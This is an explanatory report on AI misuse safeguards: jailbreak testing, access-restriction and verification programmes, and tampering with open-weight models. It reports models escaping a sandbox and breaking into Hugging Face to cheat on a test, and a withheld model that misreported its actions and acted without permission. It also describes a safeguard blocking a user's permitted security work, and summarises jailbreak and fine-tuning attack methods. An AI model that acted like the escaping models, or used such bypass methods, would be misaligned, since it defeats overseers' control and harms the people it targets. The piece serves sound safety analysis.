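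Bounty hunters aren't the most capable attackers, however. None of them found a complete jailbreak of the third system, but according to a footnote in the paper, experts outside the programme did, with automated tools and a lot of effort. An organisation capable of building a weapon could presumably hire similar people.

### Experts against the strongest models

The models that did best on FAR.AI's leaderboard have also faced attackers who could invent and adapt methods. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.5 in its tests, but the UK institute jailbroke the model in six hours. The Decoder reports that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify the final version.

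GPT-5.6 did no better. The institute found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours, according to the security company Penligent's summary of OpenAI's documentation. The jailbroken model appeared to be no less capable. OpenAI blocked the specific attacks, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. Fable 5's record is much the same, since the institute also found its first jailbreak of that model within hours.

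FAR.AI tested all three models after these findings, so its clean results may partly reflect successful repairs. But its attacks were also much easier to resist. The institute expected to find more jailbreaks, which suggests that the difference in attackers explains most of the gap between the two sets of results.

The rounds of testing on GPT-5.6 come close to a direct test of repeated repair, since OpenAI fixed what the institute found and the institute then tested the model again. If the repairs were making the model harder to bypass, each round should have taken longer than the one before, so a record of those times would be better evidence than any leaderboard.

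Safeguards may have improved between 2025 and 2026, even though a bypass took seven hours in the first year and six in the second. The seven hours were for biology and the six for cybersecurity, which developers have usually defended less well. If cybersecurity was among the subjects that took Davies's team ten minutes, six hours is a large improvement. Davies also said that his team developed more sophisticated attacks each time defenders made progress. If attackers are getting better and still need about as long, the safeguards must be getting better too, although an attacker would care only about the time.

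Adaptive attackers have beaten defences that passed fixed tests, and in February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks even for the best-defended systems. Less specialised attackers also gain from persistence. In May 2026, Cisco published tests of 15 models in which attackers tried to get a harmful answer with either a single message or a whole conversation. Using a conversation raised their success rate from 2.19% to 11.16% on Claude Opus 4.5 and from 2.74% to 24.68% on GPT-5.4, so testing only single messages would have understated the risk for both models. Three Amazon models, however, resisted conversations better than single messages.

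A model's settings can affect how hard it is to bypass as much as patches do. Cisco found that letting one version of Grok reason before answering lowered the success rate of attacks in conversations by almost 45 percentage points. FAR.AI ran most of its tests with a high level of reasoning, which generally makes a model harder to jailbreak. A customer who chooses a faster setting may therefore get less protection than the leaderboard suggests.

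The security company Gray Swan launched the newest comparison in December 2026. In this comparison too, safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, warned that attackers are becoming more sophisticated.

### When machines do the searching

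Hours of expert time are a useful measure only while experts do most of the work, and much of that work is being automated. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times article republished by The Indian Express, describes a demonstration the institute's experts gave the Times. A chatbot refused to answer when they asked about anthrax. They then used their own software to send it thousands of prompts, and it eventually gave them a recipe.

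Automation could cancel out the effect of repairs. Suppose a developer's patches make a jailbreak take ten times as long to find, but better software cuts the cost of each hour of searching to a tenth. The attacker spends as much money as before. To make jailbreaks more expensive to find, developers have to improve their safeguards faster than the cost of searching falls.

Developers can automate the search too. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of computing on AI chips to look for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, and said it would keep searching after release. Even at $1 per chip-hour, that would cost more than $700,000, far more than most attackers could spend. A developer can also search before the model is public and without risking a ban, whereas an outsider's thousands of failed prompts all pass through the developer's monitoring. Still, the UK institute's experts found universal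 jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 despite OpenAI's spending. A huge automated search can miss jailbreaks that a few skilled people find in an afternoon, perhaps because the software keeps trying the kinds of attack its designers thought of.

### Who pays the higher price

Bypassing safeguards has become harder, most of all for people who copy jailbreaks from the internet. Public methods and simple combinations of them now mostly fail on the best-defended models, for the subjects that developers guard most closely. A novice would have to invent a new method, which the UK institute expects would take far longer than the seven hours its expert needed.

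Bypassing a model has also become harder for skilled attackers, but by much less. Seven hours of work would cost $3,500 even at $500 an hour, which is trivial for a government or a well-funded criminal group. Such groups may have more trouble finding someone with the necessary skill and keeping accounts open while that person works.

Attackers can also switch to another model. Finding a jailbreak for Grok 4.5 costs about $58, so if it could help with explosives as well as Fable 5 could, an attacker would have no reason to try to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Further repairs to Fable 5 would then do almost nothing to prevent an attack. Repairs matter for abilities that less protected models don't have, such as finding software flaws that other models miss.

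Some models are still much harder to compromise than others. In Gray Swan's tests of prompt injection, the kind of attack that Tensor Trust players used, a series of up to 15 attacks compromised Google's best model 2.3% of the time and an open-weight Nvidia model 94.3% of the time. The difficulty of jailbreaking probably varies between models by a similar amount.

The advantage of a well-defended model is also temporary, because other developers can build a model with the same abilities more cheaply each year, and some of them won't guard it well. The UK institute argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models are still worthwhile because they delay the moment when a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available. During that delay, which it calls an "adaptation buffer", software companies can fix flaws and governments can prepare for attacks. A safeguard that lasts six months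 before somebody releases an unguarded equivalent is therefore useful if companies and governments use that time to prepare.

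## What does restricting access involve, and does it prevent misuse?

Safeguards on the strongest models give everyone else time to prepare, and a developer can gain more time by restricting who can use a model. Access restriction includes several measures, the most drastic of which is withdrawing the model entirely. Developers use the milder ones every day, whether or not anyone has found a jailbreak, but people who call access restriction the only response left often mean full withdrawal.

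| Measure | What it stops | Who bears the cost | How fast the developer can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banning an account | One person's attempts, until they open another account | That user, and researchers banned by mistake | Minutes, once somebody reviews the case |
| Limiting use | Attacks that need many attempts or many answers | Heavy users | Immediately |
| Sending risky requests to a weaker model | Help that the weaker model can't give | Anyone whose harmless request looks risky | Weeks, if the classifier needs retraining |
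| Reserving abilities for verified users | Anonymous misuse of those abilities | People who can't or won't prove who they are | Days or weeks for each applicant |
| Staged release | Misuse while defenders prepare | Everyone outside the first group | Weeks or months |
| Excluding a country or nationality | Use by people who can't hide where they come from | Every honest person in the excluded group | As soon as whoever made the rule lifts it |
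| Withdrawing the model | All outside use | Every customer | Hours, once everyone agrees |

A developer can ban an account, cap its use or divert its requests without knowing who owns it, but a banned user may be able to return with just a new email address. Verifying users or excluding them by nationality requires the developer to know something about them. If it can't find that out, it has to block everyone, as Anthropic did in June 2026.

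Reversing a restriction is usually quick technically, because the developer still holds the model. Most of the delay comes from the people who have to agree. In late June, OpenAI planned a limited first release of its next model at the government's request. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff this was not the company's preferred long-term arrangement. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, an essay by a former White House staffer, complained that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to win approval, and predicted that the answer would be no until somebody wrote a standard. That prediction was too pessimistic, since officials lifted the controls on Fable 5 within about a week. But a restriction with no stated conditions for ending it can last as long as officials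 feel uneasy.

### How identity supplies the missing context

A filter that reads only the text can't tell a vaccine researcher from an attacker who types the same question. The same is true in cybersecurity, where companies hire people to break into their systems and report the weaknesses. These people do much the same things as criminal hackers. Anthropic writes that the difference lies in who is doing the work and under what authorisation. It said it would block this kind of work on Fable 5 "until we have better controls to limit access to known good actors".

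OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how such controls change a model's answers. One request asked for code that demonstrates a published software flaw. A defender might use such code to check that a repair works. For an ordinary user, the system blocked the request or offered safer help, such as a tool to check for the flaw. For a verified defender, the same model wrote the code. When the next request was to try the attack on a live system, the verified defender's version declined, but GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive model for a smaller group, carried it out.

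Whether that second request was legitimate depends on who owns the live system, and a passport doesn't show that. Anthropic asks many teams applying to do such work to confirm that somebody with authority over the system approves each test in advance. A developer would find it hard to check that promise for every request.

Identity checks probably help as much by deterring people as by screening them. An attacker who has shown a passport knows that the developer keeps records, which make the attacker much easier to find afterwards. The checks work less well against a foreign intelligence service, which can supply a real employee of a real company.

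### From a few dozen companies to anyone with a passport

Project Glasswing was a staged release that gave its members about two months to repair their software before Fable 5 became public. A company can repair its own servers in that time, but many other repairs take longer to reach people. Android fixes, for example, typically took about six months to reach Pixel phones. After the public release, Fable 5's safeguards had to protect everyone still waiting for a repair.

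Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (August 2026) describes a way for more customers to benefit from Mythos 5 without prompting it directly. The company's scanning tool, Claude Security, runs the model on a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs, which a person has to approve. The customer can't request anything else from the model, so there are far fewer opportunities for a jailbreak. The list could still be useful to an attacker. Anthropic intends customers to scan code they own, but anyone can copy open-source code, and a flaw in it affects everyone who runs it.

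Anthropic has since opened direct access to Mythos models through a verification programme with three tiers. This is how Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes them:

| Tier | Typical work | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malicious software, responding to attacks, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
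| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

An individual has to show a physical photo ID, possibly take a live selfie, and describe their security work. The Red Team tier requires much more. For example, a small testing firm without an industry accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. The US government helps review every application for the top tier.

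In the summer, Katie Moussouris argued that most of the organisations needing help would never qualify for Mythos. Anthropic loosened the restriction considerably over about six months, and by the autumn an individual researcher with a passport and a paid account could apply to use a Mythos model for defensive work.

In April, while Anthropic was giving Mythos Preview to only about 40 organisations, OpenAI was opening more of its cyber tools to verified users, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI announced that it was expanding access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and argued that no company should decide centrally who gets to defend themselves.

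The OpenAI programme, now part of a product suite called Daybreak, has become stricter for the newest models. Individuals can join its Blue tier, and approved organisations can join its Red tier. OpenAI says Blue membership doesn't relax the safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra or GPT-6.2 Sol. An independent researcher can therefore get reduced safeguards on Anthropic's latest Mythos model but not on OpenAI's latest models, the opposite of what the companies' positions in April suggested.

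### How good the vetting has to be

Vetting makes attackers rarer among a model's users, but the developer then relaxes the safeguards for the users it has vetted. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports the effect on a set of advanced requests, such as chaining several exploits together. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them for ordinary users and 2.0% for Blue members. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which the company reserves for the Red tier, completed 95.0%.

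In Amer and colleagues' formula for expected damage, vetting can offset an attacker's higher chance of success by making attackers rarer. If we treat the completion rates as that chance, it rises from 1.5% to 95%, a factor of about 63. Vetting then has to make attackers at least 63 times rarer to keep the expected damage per use from rising.

This is only a rough guide, because an attacker with a jailbreak would succeed far more than 1.5% of the time on the public model, so the true factor is probably smaller. The Red tier also has far fewer users, so its total damage could be lower even if each use were riskier. Still, a vetting process that turned away only nine attackers in ten could easily make each use more dangerous than before. OpenAI accepts that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risk but argues that helping defenders is worth it.

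### When the wrong people get in

The best-known failure of access restriction happened on the first day of Project Glasswing. A handful of people in a private group on the chat service Discord gained access to Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic had called too dangerous to release. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that they got in partly because one of them worked for an outside contractor. They also guessed the model's online address, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. Anthropic investigated and said it had found no evidence that its core systems were affected.

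eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos* reports that the group showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, and that its members said they only wanted to explore. If that is true, the incident did little harm. The restriction also kept out nearly everybody else. But access was limited to a few dozen organisations, and the group still got in on the first day without having to jailbreak the model, so it is hard to call access restriction a dependable alternative to safeguards.

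A restricted model can also be a more valuable target than a public one, because the developer has already relaxed its classifiers for vetted users. Someone who gets into a programme for those users therefore faces weaker safeguards than someone who takes over another person's Fable 5 account.

Vetted people may turn out to be dangerous. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) lists the abuse of trusted users' exemptions as one way to get help with a weapon, but describes it as unlikely. Documented cases are hard to find, perhaps because they are rare or because companies don't publicise them. The nearest example is in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, which reports that Anthropic blocked scientists from using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. The scientists may have had only ordinary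 accounts, but they may well have had the credentials that a verification programme for biology would presumably check.

The risk of an incident grows with the number of approved users. If each user has a 0.1% chance per year of misusing their access or losing a credential, a team of 75 has about a 7% chance of at least one incident in a year, and a programme with 2,000 members has an 86% chance. OpenAI says that thousands of security professionals take part in Daybreak. Small risks also add up when someone keeps trying to get past a safeguard that blocks 99% of attempts, so this problem counts against both access restriction and patching.

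### Cancelling a leaked key

Restricted access can be quicker to repair than a bypassed safeguard. The failure may be a leaked password or key, which, unlike a jailbreak, the developer can cancel in seconds. In its 2025 report, Anthropic expected even simple adjustments to its classifiers to take up to ten days, and new kinds of defence to take weeks or months.

Stolen keys can also expire without the developer knowing about the leak, whereas nobody can make unknown jailbreaks expire on a schedule. Members of Anthropic's programme who log in with API keys, the strings of characters that programs use in place of a password, must replace them at least every seven days. A key stolen at a random moment in that period works for another three and a half days on average. From 15 December 2026, even the lowest tier must replace long-lived keys with login methods that a fake website can't capture.

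Anthropic also pays outside firms to watch for stolen keys on black markets, especially keys from organisations with exemptions. Stolen keys are much easier to search for than unknown jailbreaks because the company knows which keys it has issued.

Cancelling a stolen key can't take back an exploit that the thief has already obtained, and a dishonest employee of an approved company will receive the new key. Unless access expires, somebody also has to notice the misuse to stop it. Hackread's *Discord-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos AI in Vendor Breach* (2026) dates Anthropic's investigation to about two weeks after the launch of Mythos Preview, which is enough time to ask the model a great many questions.

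Access can also spread through resale. OpenAI forbids Daybreak members from passing their access on to customers. Anthropic lets security firms use its models on a client's behalf if they get separate approval, but the client may receive only the finished work and can't prompt the model. These rules restrain honest companies and give developers grounds to remove any that break them.

### The developer who used another model

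In November 2026, a software engineer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to look for simple security flaws in his own project. Claude found one that took a single line to fix. Then the cyber safeguards stopped the work, and Claude referred him to the verification programme. He finished the job with GLM 5.3, an open-weight model running on servers in the EU.

Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit* that Anthropic's usage policy explicitly allows people to test systems they own. The engineer hadn't broken any rule, but a filter can't determine who owns a project. The engineer's blog post received more than 500 points on the forum Hacker News, so other programmers evidently cared about the problem.

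This is one person's account, and he didn't say which Claude model he used. He could have applied for Defense Access and perhaps had an answer in two days, but that is a long wait for someone in the middle of an evening's work when another model will do the job immediately.

The block also seems to have protected nobody. If GLM 5.3, an open model, could find the remaining flaws for the owner, it could also find them for an attacker who had a copy of the code. Only flaws that GLM 5.3 could not find would have justified the block.

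Cornelißen cites the FBI for the view that attackers prefer models without such safeguards. An attacker who switches models avoids the identity check and the developer's monitoring, while an honest company may have contracts or security rules that limit which models it can use. A restriction can therefore hinder defenders more than the people it is meant to stop.

Joining a verification programme has drawbacks. Anthropic requires members to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse, although some organisations are exempt. If a company is testing its own product, those conversations may describe flaws it hasn't repaired yet, which would make a collection of them valuable to attackers. Anthropic also warns that, even for members, its safeguards still block some permitted work.

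Complaints about refusals extend beyond Anthropic. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that leading models from several companies were refusing requests from many defenders. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), some researchers say the limits on Daybreak's Blue tier put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. The Blue tier's 2.0% completion rate may be weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the test used the kind of advanced offensive work that OpenAI reserves for the Red tier. Blue members may get much more help with reviewing code or analysing malicious software.

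People outside a restricted-access programme can still benefit from it. OpenAI used GPT-6 Cyber, which it first released to selected Red customers, to find at least 81 new flaws in the Firefox browser. Developers have patched them all, so everyone who updates Firefox is safer. Exclusion most hurts people who have unusual software of their own, because no vetted team is likely to examine it.

### Models that never leave the company

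A developer can also decide not to release a model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company pauses internal training or holds back models when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. It gives the example of GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release around October.

Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI cancelled the release because the model wasn't always honest about what it had done, went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe. These problems had nothing to do with jailbreaks. A better classifier for harmful requests wouldn't solve them, because the request can be harmless and the user honest. OpenAI was offering a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by the end of November, so customers waited only weeks for a replacement.

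Withholding a model prevents customers from misusing it, but the company's own staff still use it. In July 2026, OpenAI tested versions of GPT-5.6 Sol without guardrails, along with a more capable unreleased model. The models escaped from their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on the test. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* notes that the public couldn't use any of these models, and warns that a malicious employee could misuse an internal model or hand its weights to a foreign government.

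OpenAI concluded that it shouldn't rely on isolation alone. It now trains its leading models without live internet access, uses other models to test the barriers, and monitors every internal use that involves tools. These are also safeguards, but against the model and the staff rather than customers. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that staff at both companies worry that some of their unreleased models are too dangerous to release. Internal safeguards may soon matter more, because if the companies keep more models in-house for that reason, more of the risk will be in-house too.

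### Why restriction still needs safeguards

A verification programme depends heavily on the safeguards it relaxes. The three tiers of Anthropic's programme offer the same models and differ mainly in which requests the safeguards let through. OpenAI said it had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less and didn't intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. Most of the capability it reserved for vetted defenders was therefore already in the model it sold to everyone.

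Somebody who jailbreaks the public model can get the abilities reserved for verified users without passing an identity check. The check is therefore only as strong as the public model's safeguards. If a developer stopped patching those safeguards and relied on verification instead, attackers would soon get around it.

A developer can reduce this dependence by keeping some abilities out of the public model. OpenAI has partly done this with GPT-6 Cyber. By OpenAI's account, it does better than GPT-6 Astra on most cyber tasks even when Astra doesn't refuse, so someone who jailbreaks Astra gets less help with an attack than someone with a place in the programme would. But OpenAI would have to preserve that gap with each new public model, which will be difficult because customers want models that understand code well, and such models are likely to be good at finding flaws in it.

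Withdrawing a model entirely prevents customers from misusing it, so no safeguards on their requests are needed. When access is only restricted, some safeguards still apply to even the most trusted users. Anthropic prohibits extortion and mass destruction of data in every access tier, and giving a member cyber access doesn't change the biology safeguards. OpenAI added more monitoring for GPT-6 Cyber. These measures limit the damage if a vetted user is dishonest or has their account stolen.

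Restricting access also helps safeguards work. Bans limit how often an attacker can try, and records tied to a real name make a successful attack riskier for them. Verification also lets a developer block more requests from unverified users without turning away every professional. Fable 5's wide safety margin would have hindered defenders much less in June if the people it wrongly blocked could have gained access through a two-day identity check.

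## What can be done once a model's weights are public?

Bans, identity checks and new classifiers all depend on the developer running the model on its own computers. People who download an open-weight model run it on theirs, where the developer can't see or block their requests. If the developer publishes classifiers along with the model, users can switch them off. The developer can also publish a safer version, but users can keep running the original.

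A patch for an open-weight model stops an attacker only if the attacker installs it. Software companies also rely on other people to install their updates, but those people have a reason to do so because the updates protect them.

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded more than three million times a month. Removing the model from download sites would make it harder to get, but existing copies would still work and people could still share them.

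Stolen weights create the same problem. A developer can cancel a stolen key but has no way to disable a stolen copy of the model, and the thief can alter that copy like any open-weight model. Theft can be worse than publication because the thief may get a model that its developer considered too dangerous to release. But a government that steals a model may keep it secret, so fewer people could misuse it.

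The size of the largest models gives developers some protection against theft. The weights of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, take up about 1.56 terabytes, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (Tom's Hardware). Copying that much data at 100 megabits per second would take about 35 hours. A developer that limits how fast data can leave its network has more time to notice a theft.

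### How further training removes safeguards

Businesses often train a model further on their own examples to adapt it to their work. The same process can undo safety training.

Stanford HAI's *Can Foundation Models Be Safe When Adversaries Can Customize Them?* (2023) describes an early demonstration in which researchers overrode many of the safeguards of OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo by training it on ten harmful examples, for about $0.20. They didn't need its weights, because OpenAI let customers train the model through its own service. Overriding the safeguards of Meta's open-weight Llama 2 took similar effort, and training on even harmless examples could weaken both models' safeguards. So a closed model that customers can retrain may carry much the same risk as an open one, although its developer can still end the training service.

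Newer open-weight models have the same weakness. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 small models against nine kinds of tampering. Every model became far more willing to give harmful answers under at least one kind, while losing no more than a tenth of its score on a general knowledge test. Two larger models were about as vulnerable. The researchers graded how specific and convincing the harmful answers were, so the results don't show whether those answers would help an attacker much.

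Many attackers don't have to disable safeguards themselves. Casper and colleagues report that people have already retrained thousands of open-weight text models to remove them. Other models have few safeguards to begin with. The nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the risky cybersecurity and biology tasks SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. NIST reports that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting cyberattacks in tests by British and US government testers.

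### Training a model to resist tampering

Some researchers try to make safeguards harder to remove. The Stanford article described an early attempt called a "self-destructing model", which does its intended job well but is hard to retrain for harmful uses. In a small experiment, an attacker who tried to retrain such a model did little better than if they had started from scratch.

Later defences have mostly disappointed. Researchers often measure a defence's resistance to harmful training in training steps, each a small adjustment to the weights. Papers that propose a defence often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of steps. Casper and colleagues found that when other researchers test these defences, the best last only several hundred steps.

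Hossain and colleagues applied seven defences to three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks. Two of the defences cut some models' scores on a general knowledge test from around 40% to under 10%, yet the models still gave harmful answers after tampering. Against a much weaker form of tampering, one defence lowered a model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Such a defence might protect a company from weakening its own model by accident, but a determined attacker can keep training the model.

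A defence that withstands more fine-tuning wouldn't necessarily be expensive to defeat. Casper and colleagues point out that even thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

If a model never learned about a subject, an attacker has to teach it that subject instead of just removing its refusals. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training models with 6.9 billion parameters (weights) from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text.

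Before training some of the models, the researchers filtered out biology text that could be relevant to weapons. A program flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list. The strictest filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training text. A milder version used a classifier in the last phase of training to keep flagged documents that were harmless. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training the model.

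The filtered models knew much less about the risky topics than the unfiltered model and did about as well on unrelated subjects. The researchers then trained the filtered models on 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed. The models still showed substantial resistance to this training after 10,000 steps, more than ten times as many as the best defences added after the original training could withstand.

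That much further training took about 17 hours on two chips, which would cost roughly $100 at $3 per chip-hour. O'Brien and colleagues think finding good training material would be a bigger obstacle than computing. The collection they used, together with related collections and tests, cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material might be harder to obtain. But if one group pays for the material and publishes its retrained model, everyone else gets the missing knowledge for free.

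Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered out individual tokens instead of whole documents, so that the rest of a mostly harmless article could stay in the training text. They used medicine as a safe stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. Removing whole documents had a much smaller effect, equivalent to cutting compute to about 1/30.

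Filtering had a greater effect on larger models, which is encouraging because leading models are far larger than any in these experiments. After filtering, restoring the largest model's medical ability took 13 times as much further training as after "unlearning", a technique that tries to remove knowledge from a finished model. However, larger models needed less retraining in proportion to their original training, so the protection from filtering may not grow as fast as the resources of people who can run very large models.

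Both studies used harmless substitutes for dangerous abilities. O'Brien and colleagues measured knowledge with test questions, which is very different from measuring whether a model can help somebody make a weapon. Casper and colleagues cite a case in which researchers applied filtering to gpt-oss and found it ineffective. The results may depend heavily on how a developer does the filtering.

A filtered model can also use information that somebody gives it. O'Brien and colleagues' models did well on questions about dangerous biology when the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer. Adding another defence helped, but no combination held up when the researchers both retrained the model and supplied the passage. A person who already has the right document may not need the model, though the model could still help someone who doesn't understand the document.

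Cybersecurity is harder to filter out of training data than biology because finding software flaws requires many of the same skills as writing good code. Moonshot tried such filtering with Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced in October 2026. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the company removed cyber-related material from training but kept general coding skills. On Moonshot's test of finding and exploiting flaws, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. It failed about twice as often as that version but still did better than its predecessor, so filtering slowed the growth of its hacking ability but didn't stop it.

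Filtering training data could also protect closed models, because someone who jailbreaks or steals a model can't extract knowledge it lacks. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could keep risky knowledge in a separate database and give the model access to it only when serving trusted users. Identity checks would then depend less on the public model's refusals.

### How much time withholding weights buys

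Keeping a model's weights private lets its developer continue patching it. It also delays other people's access to the same abilities, but only until someone publishes an equally capable open-weight model. Estimates of this delay range from about three months to more than six.

In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM-5.3, then the best open-weight model on its cybersecurity index, matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. In December the engineer Sebastian Raschka put the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind closed models overall. For each open-weight model, he looks up when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as well on a fixed index of general ability, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*.

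The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) made its own comparison for cybersecurity in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026).

| Measured by | Date | What was compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
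| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability, Amazon's Ergo | 175 days |

Part of the difference comes from the subject, since open-weight models seem to be further behind in cybersecurity than in general. The Decoder suggests a reason for Kimi K3's lag, which is that it may have learned largely from the answers of Anthropic's Claude models. A US government science adviser has accused Moonshot of training the model on Fable's answers. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced requests for help with cyberattacks, so Kimi K3 would have had few such answers to learn from. If this is right, safeguards on a hosted model also slow the spread of its dangerous abilities to open-weight models, a benefit that counting jailbreaks doesn't capture.

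The measured lag also depends on the date. Epoch AI published its cybersecurity figure before Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. By Raschka's measure, that model was 64 days behind on the day of its release and 93 days behind on 3 December, because the lag grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears.

The estimated lag also depends on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, put open-weight models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can tune a model to public tests, deliberately or not. In *On Kimi K3*, written in July, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argued that the model probably did better on tests than in practice, and guessed that its real lag was about six months.

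Raschka compares open-weight models only with closed models that the public can use. Restricted and unreleased models are further ahead, so withholding a model from the start gains more time than his figures show.

For cybersecurity, a reasonable estimate is that open-weight models catch up with a closed model four to seven months after its public release. AISI measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the lag may be getting shorter. However, Epoch AI's later figure is near the top of AISI's new range, and the next big advance may not spread as quickly. In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, while the best US models completed 28.5.

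Running a model can also require hardware that most people don't have. Kimi K3 needs at least eight of Nvidia's most powerful data-centre chips. According to a report by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, described in Tom's Hardware, the model is open but most people who have the weights can't run it. A criminal group could rent the hardware. Someone with an ordinary computer has to use a smaller, weaker model, but Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer chips catch up with the best ones within about a year.

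One company's decision to withhold its weights achieves little if a competitor publishes an equivalent model. A government could restrict all the companies in its country at once. In October 2026 China, where several of the leading open-weight developers are based, proposed export controls on some AI tools for finding software flaws and a ban on exporting AI technology that generates malicious software. If the final rules treat publishing weights as an export, they could considerably lengthen the delay before an equivalent model is published.

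### The case for publishing weights

Organisations can run an open-weight model without sending confidential data to its developer, and nobody else can change their copy or take it away. A company that relied on an open-weight model didn't have to stop work when Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June 2026.

Open weights also make safety research possible outside the large companies. Hossain and colleagues could test 21 models because anyone can download and alter them. O'Brien and colleagues published their filtered models so that others could study the effects of the missing knowledge.

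Defenders also benefit from open-weight models. Moonshot argues that these models help more organisations check their own software, including old systems that get little attention. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's escaped models broke into its systems in July 2026. Open-weight models can also be very cheap to run, which helps attackers as well as defenders. AISI estimated that one long attempt at a simulated cyberattack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model didn't get as far.

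People already misuse open weights on a large scale. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. This gives developers a strong reason to test, before publishing a model, how easily people can alter it. Yet Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such tests before release.

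A developer can keep many of the benefits by publishing the weights later. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro as a hosted service for a few weeks before the planned release of the weights. During such a period, a developer can watch how people use the model, fix problems, and cancel the release if it finds something serious. A developer could also let users download most of a model and keep the rest on its own computers. Casper and colleagues warn that attackers can easily reconstruct a small missing part, and constant communication between the two parts makes the model slower.

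### Protecting the targets

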